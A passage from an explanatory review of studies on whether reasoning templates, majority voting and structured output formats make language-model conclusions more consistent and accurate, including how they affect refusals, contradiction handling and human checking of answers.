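The long prompt made the untrained models refuse more appropriately, but not reliably. It also raised their grounding scores a great deal, but the gain is partly an artefact, because the 40-word prompt never explained the citation format and uncited claims count as ungrounded. All four untrained models gave the right answer less often with the long prompt, perhaps because they also refused some questions they could have answered.

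Two other prompting methods also failed to make the models refuse reliably when they should. With Chain-of-Note, which has the model write notes on each document before it answers, none of the three models tested made any of the 128 necessary refusals. Taking notes on the evidence evidently doesn't make a model check whether the evidence is sufficient. With worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the models made between 32 and 85 of the necessary refusals. Their refusal scores were 0.30–0.53, higher than with the long prompt for two of the three models but far below the scores of the trained models.

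Another test gave the models the correct conflict type in advance. This worsened most scores for the untrained models, and grounding fell by 0.238. A template with a step for identifying the conflict type may therefore not help, even if the model identifies it correctly.

The trained models' average scores changed by no more than 0.034 on any measure across three prompts, including one of intermediate length. The untrained models' refusal score varied by 0.240–0.398. The trained structure was much less affected by a change of prompt than STAR, which lost most or all of its benefit when Jo embedded it in a longer prompt. Mishra and colleagues used temperature zero and did not measure whether repeated runs on the same question agreed.

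Training also gives the model several hundred correct answers to learn from, which a template does not. To separate the effect of those answers from that of the structure, Mishra and colleagues trained two of the models on the same examples with the reasoning removed. Under the 40-word prompt, these models did worse on every measure than those trained with the full structure. But the structured examples also labeled each document and each conflict. A model trained on those labels without the fixed sequence of steps might do just as well, and Mishra and colleagues list that comparison as future work.

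### Learning to stop at a contradiction

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) trained models to check for contradictory premises before deducing anything. Their puzzles all follow one pattern, in which Anne is green or blue and a chain of rules implies that she is cold, rough, young and nice. The contradictory version adds that Anne is not cold or not nice. The researchers' convention is that the model should then stop and mark every statement about her false.

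Three models without this training solved every clean puzzle and none of the contradictory ones. A model that missed the contradiction and kept giving its old answers would produce this same result, with a flip rate of zero.

GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56.0% of 800 questions about contradictory puzzles. It often detected the inconsistency during its check but then ignored it. For example, given that A implies B, that A is true and that B is false, it would detect the conflict but still conclude that B must be true. A template with a heading for contradictions could fail in the same way.

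After the full training, models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters solved every test puzzle, clean or contradictory. Since they solved the clean ones, they can't have simply learned to answer "false" every time. But the training and test puzzles followed the same pattern, and the models had learned a convention that GPT-4o had less reason to follow.

Bao and colleagues also tested a smaller model on ordinary English sentences that it had not seen in training. It recognised 89.4% of the contradictions in one collection, compared with 34.1% after standard training. That collection contained only contradictions, so the test didn't measure how often the model would wrongly label other sentences as contradictions.

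One stage of the training targeted consistency by penalising the model for changing its output when the researchers reworded the rules without changing their meaning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on heavily reworded puzzles rose from 63.5% to 99.3%, but accuracy on contradictory ones fell from 100% to 34.4%. The model had become less sensitive to changes in the premises, including those that should have changed its answer.

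A further stage rewarded the model whenever its answer matched that of a program that applied the rules correctly. This brought accuracy on contradictory puzzles back to 100% but lowered it to 77.3% on the reworded ones. The larger model reached 100% on both.

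## Whether a steadier conclusion is a better one

The fourth premise is that a steadier conclusion is more often right, or more accurately reflects what the input leaves open. Majority voting, in which the user runs the same prompt several times and keeps the most common answer, is a useful test of this premise because it makes conclusions steadier without a template.

### Voting instead of a template

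Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write 40 chains of thought for each question, then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. They explained that different correct lines of reasoning arrive at the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. The method needs a fixed set of possible answers to count, so it suits a choice between "before", "after" and "cannot tell" better than a written report.

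Suppose that each run on the delivery file has a 70% chance of answering "after" and otherwise answers "before". A vote of five returns "after" if at least three of the runs do:

P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

| Runs per vote | Chance that "after" wins | Flip rate of the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 3% |

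None of these numbers depends on when the truck arrived. A vote of five raises accuracy from 70% to 84% if "after" is right, but lowers it from 30% to 16% if "after" is wrong. In a collection with equal numbers of both kinds of file, accuracy would be 50% with or without voting, even though voting would make the verdicts steadier.

Voting can also hide uncertainty. If 40% of runs answer "after", 30% "before" and 30% "cannot tell", a vote over enough runs almost always returns "after", even though most runs gave a different answer.

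### Agreement and accuracy

The harmful case is common on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) ran two small models 64 times on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Compared with a single run, voting over 64 runs lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Bahuguna counted every drop equally, so a fall from a 2% chance to zero counted the same as a fall of 47 points.

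High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy in larger models either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 model answers gathered by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who ran each assigned question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82% on average), but its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent but not more accurate.

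Accuracy can also improve while consistency stays the same. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step on GPQA, the accuracy of individual runs rose by 6.7 points, but average agreement barely moved (80% without reasoning, 79% with it). Answers with more agreement were more often right in all of Ding's comparisons, but the correlation was weak to moderate.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. A vote is less likely to remove mistakes that match. But the models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were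 right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A strong model may give the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) ran several models five times on questions from the US law school admission test. When the models missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong answer in all five runs. Over 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and changed none from right to wrong.

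Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that such gains no longer justify the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on mathematics problems with 15 runs, for about 15 times as many tokens. That is a small gain in accuracy but removes four-fifths of the errors, which could be worth paying for in an investigation. (Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.)

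Polling different models doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the user needs an answer key to know which model is best.

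All these questions have known answers, and none was designed to contain conflicting evidence. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing such conflict in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 models 200 radiology questions, in one condition with a clinician's explanation that supported the right answer, and in another with the same explanation plus a distracting or partly conflicting sentence. The extra sentence lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 92.5%. In the models on which they tried voting, usually over 20 runs, voting changed the results by no more than one point in any condition. The conflict was mild, though, and the right answer never depended on a missing fact.

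### The case for showing the disagreement

A vote among runs on the delivery file adds no information about the gate clock. If 14 of 20 runs conclude "after", the investigator learns more from the split than from the winning verdict, especially if the report also gives the runs' reasons. If the runs disagreed only about whether the clock was still slow, the investigator would know to check that.

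Ni, Fan and colleagues similarly point out, in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, that when people label the same text differently, the disagreement often reflects a subjective task or an ambiguous example. A single majority label would discard that information. Disagreement between runs of one model can also be informative, even though the runs are not independent people. On the split court decisions, opposite verdicts came from sound analyses that weighed the arguments differently, so publishing only the majority verdict would conceal a defensible alternative.

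A split is best used as a warning that the case needs another look. A 14–6 split does not mean there is a 70% chance that the truck came after the alarm, because the proportion depends on the model, the temperature and the wording of the prompt. Another model might split 3–17. A unanimous answer is no more conclusive, since GPT-4.1 made confident errors.

A conclusion can be the same on every run and still make the uncertainty clear. For example, every run could answer, "After, if the clock was still slow; before, if somebody had reset it." The flip rate would then be zero. A template that reliably produced this answer would satisfy the fourth premise.

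### The case for treating identical cases alike

Some decisions cannot end with a conditional answer. Suppose two passengers on the same cancelled flight send an insurer identical claims, and the insurer's model approves such claims on 30% of runs. The insurer could pay one passenger and refuse the other, which would be unfair even if both decisions came with a competent explanation.

Inconsistent decisions also favor passengers who resubmit their claims. A passenger who submits the claim five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one approval. If the insurer has misread its own policy, the mistake is easier to find and correct when it is consistent, because one successful appeal reveals the error in all the identical cases.

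Consistency can spread an error. If the claims are valid, a system that always refuses them wrongs every passenger, while the inconsistent one wrongs 70%. Whether the consistent system is worse depends on whether anyone reviews the refusals.

But the insurer could treat identical claims fairly without a reasoning template. It could store its first decision and reuse it, or have people write an explicit rule for the disputed point. The rule is better because people can debate it before the model applies it, whereas a majority vote would only enforce whichever answer the model already tended to give. Few files are identical, though, and a verdict that is steady between runs may still change when somebody rewords or reorders the input.

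Uniform treatment is therefore a good reason to want steadier decisions about people's claims, but a weaker one in an investigation, where the aim is to find out what happened. An insurer could also both apply one rule to everybody and send claims on which the runs disagree to a human reviewer.

### What output formats cost

Structure may also affect how often the model is right. Most experiments on this vary the output format, so they do not directly test reasoning templates. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in ordinary text or in one of four formats, including JSON. They define the format tax as

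format tax = performance in free form − performance in the required format

On mathematics, science and logic questions, all six open-weight models did worse on average with a required format. They lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points when only the prompt requested the format, and between 2.3 and 8.7 when software also blocked any token that would break it. Most of the loss occurred without the software, so the request itself seems to be the main cause.

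Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not lose accuracy on average when only the prompt requested a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. When tokens were blocked, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in formats other than JSON.

The open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned before formatting. In one method, the model answered in ordinary text and then converted its answer to the required format in a second request. Compared with a single formatted reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Turning on the models' reasoning mode improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11.

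The formats that Lee and colleagues describe had a reasoning field before the answer, so even a JSON object that puts the evidence before the verdict may reduce accuracy. But requiring this field sometimes helped. On the logic puzzles, 16% of one Olmo model's free-form replies were quick guesses without any reasoning. The field acted like a reasoning template and prevented such guesses by making the model fill in its reasoning.

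### Separating the steps from the format

An experiment in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) comes close to separating the reasoning template from the output format. The first prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The second, written in plain prose, gave a reasoning template without an output format. It told the model to state its understanding of the problem, the known values and its approach, then work through the steps and verify them. The third requested the same content in JSON.

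| Model | Free-form reasoning | Template in prose | Same steps in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On 100 hard mathematics problems, the prose template made almost no difference to Sonnet's accuracy but lowered the other two models' accuracy by 8–9 points, and JSON lowered it much further. Fan attributes the 8–9 point drop to the longer prompt, but the prescribed steps could also have caused it.

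Much of Haiku's accuracy loss with JSON came from the 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its replies. With a limit of 8,192, its JSON accuracy rose to 84.0%. The 2,048-token limit may also explain part of its loss with the prose template. GPT-4o mini's JSON replies were not cut off, and a higher limit barely raised its accuracy.

Fan concludes that a format harms weaker models, meaning those with little spare capacity. Haiku and Sonnet scored about the same in free form, but on problems that both solved, Haiku typically needed 665 tokens and Sonnet 94, which suggests that Sonnet had more room for extra demands.

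It is uncertain whether Sonnet is really unaffected by the JSON format, though. It scored 93% with the full JSON prompt in one batch, but 60% and 63% in two later attempts. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's servers because the other conditions tested remained stable. But the format itself could also cause a drop that appears only with the longest JSON prompt. The more capable Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

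The fields in the JSON format also mattered. When the object had a field only for the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17%, and adding a field for reasoning brought it back to 59%. On law questions, the full JSON prompt improved Haiku's accuracy by 15 points, perhaps because it led the model to analyse the options one by one. An investigator who needs JSON would do well to let the model reason in ordinary text and convert the result afterwards.

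Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) compared formats for plans in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*. Self-Discover is a method in which a model selects some general reasoning strategies, adapts them to the task and turns them into a plan that it then follows. In the instance-level version, the model makes a new plan for every question. The researchers had two models write these plans either in JSON or in ordinary language:

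| Task | Model | JSON plan | Plan in ordinary language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 405B | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks | Mistral Large | 83.1% | 85.6% |

The model had a plan in every case, so the differences reflect how it wrote and followed the plan, not the benefit of having one.

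Another of their comparisons is more relevant to fixed templates. Llama made one JSON plan from ten examples and used it for a whole set of very similar questions about what characters in a story know and need. It answered every question correctly, compared with 73–79% when it made a new plan for each question without examples. On the mixed tasks, one shared plan per task did slightly worse than individual plans in ordinary language. A fixed template may therefore work best when cases resemble each other, and an investigator's files may differ too much for that.

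### A template that improved both

Highlighted Chain of Thought, described in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), gives the fourth premise some support. The model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts. It then reasons step by step and tags the facts it uses, so that software can display them in matching colours. The prompt prescribes both an output format and a reasoning step, which is to pick out the key facts.

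On mostly clean questions, the structured prompt made answers steadier and more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought with the same number of worked examples. Over five runs, the share of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Flash always gave the same answer rose on all five test sets, with the largest increase, from 51.2% to 62.4%, on a set of logic puzzles. Average accuracy across five models rose by 2–3 points on most groups of tasks.

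Repeating the question was enough to produce some of the accuracy gain. Even when Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the tags in the examples, accuracy was still 1.2 points above ordinary chain-of-thought, so careful tagging cannot explain all of the improvement. The models are old, and the consistency test did not include conflicting sources.

### What structure does to people who check the answer

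A slightly less accurate answer could still be preferable if people caught its mistakes more easily. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 63 students, who each had up to two minutes per answer to judge whether ten answers were right. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
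| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Recognised a right answer | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Recognised a wrong answer | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made checking faster but wrong answers more convincing. Participants varied so much that the gain of about six points on right answers could be due to chance, though the 17-point loss on wrong ones is less likely to be.

Whether the highlights are worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. At these rates, checkers with highlights would reject 14 of the right answers and accept 4.5 of the wrong ones. Without highlights, they would reject 19 and accept 2.8. Highlights reduce the total number of mistakes whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But they also lead checkers to accept more wrong answers, which in an investigation usually does more harm than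 rejecting right ones.

The highlights only changed how the reasoning looked. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared different kinds of reasoning in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in several ways, all with the right final answer, and planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for errors. Among the methods were:

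- Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Least-to-Most, which solves a series of smaller problems.
- Buffer of Thoughts, which presents a general solution template and then fills it in.

| Reasoning shown | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain-of-thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
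| Least-to-Most | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Majority answer with agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular, but people using it raised more false alarms than with free-form reasoning and found far fewer of the real errors. The false alarm rates of 19.2% and 7.7% are based on very few judgments, probably five and two false alarms out of 26 each, since each person checked each kind of reasoning once. The difference in errors found is much larger, but some of it may come from the errors themselves, because the researchers had to plant them in differently worded texts and some may have been easier to spot.

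No participants preferred the majority answer with its agreement score, and they said they would rely on it less than on free-form reasoning. But they saw only one of the majority's chains of thought and none of the minority's reasons, so this was not a fair test of showing disagreement.

People may therefore find a structured wrong answer harder to catch, just as the model was less likely to correct its mistakes in the car wash puzzle when it used a template. But both experiments on people used problems with definite answers. In the delivery case, the most likely fault is an unsupported assumption about the clock. A template that put this assumption on its own line might make it easier to notice, though neither experiment tested this.
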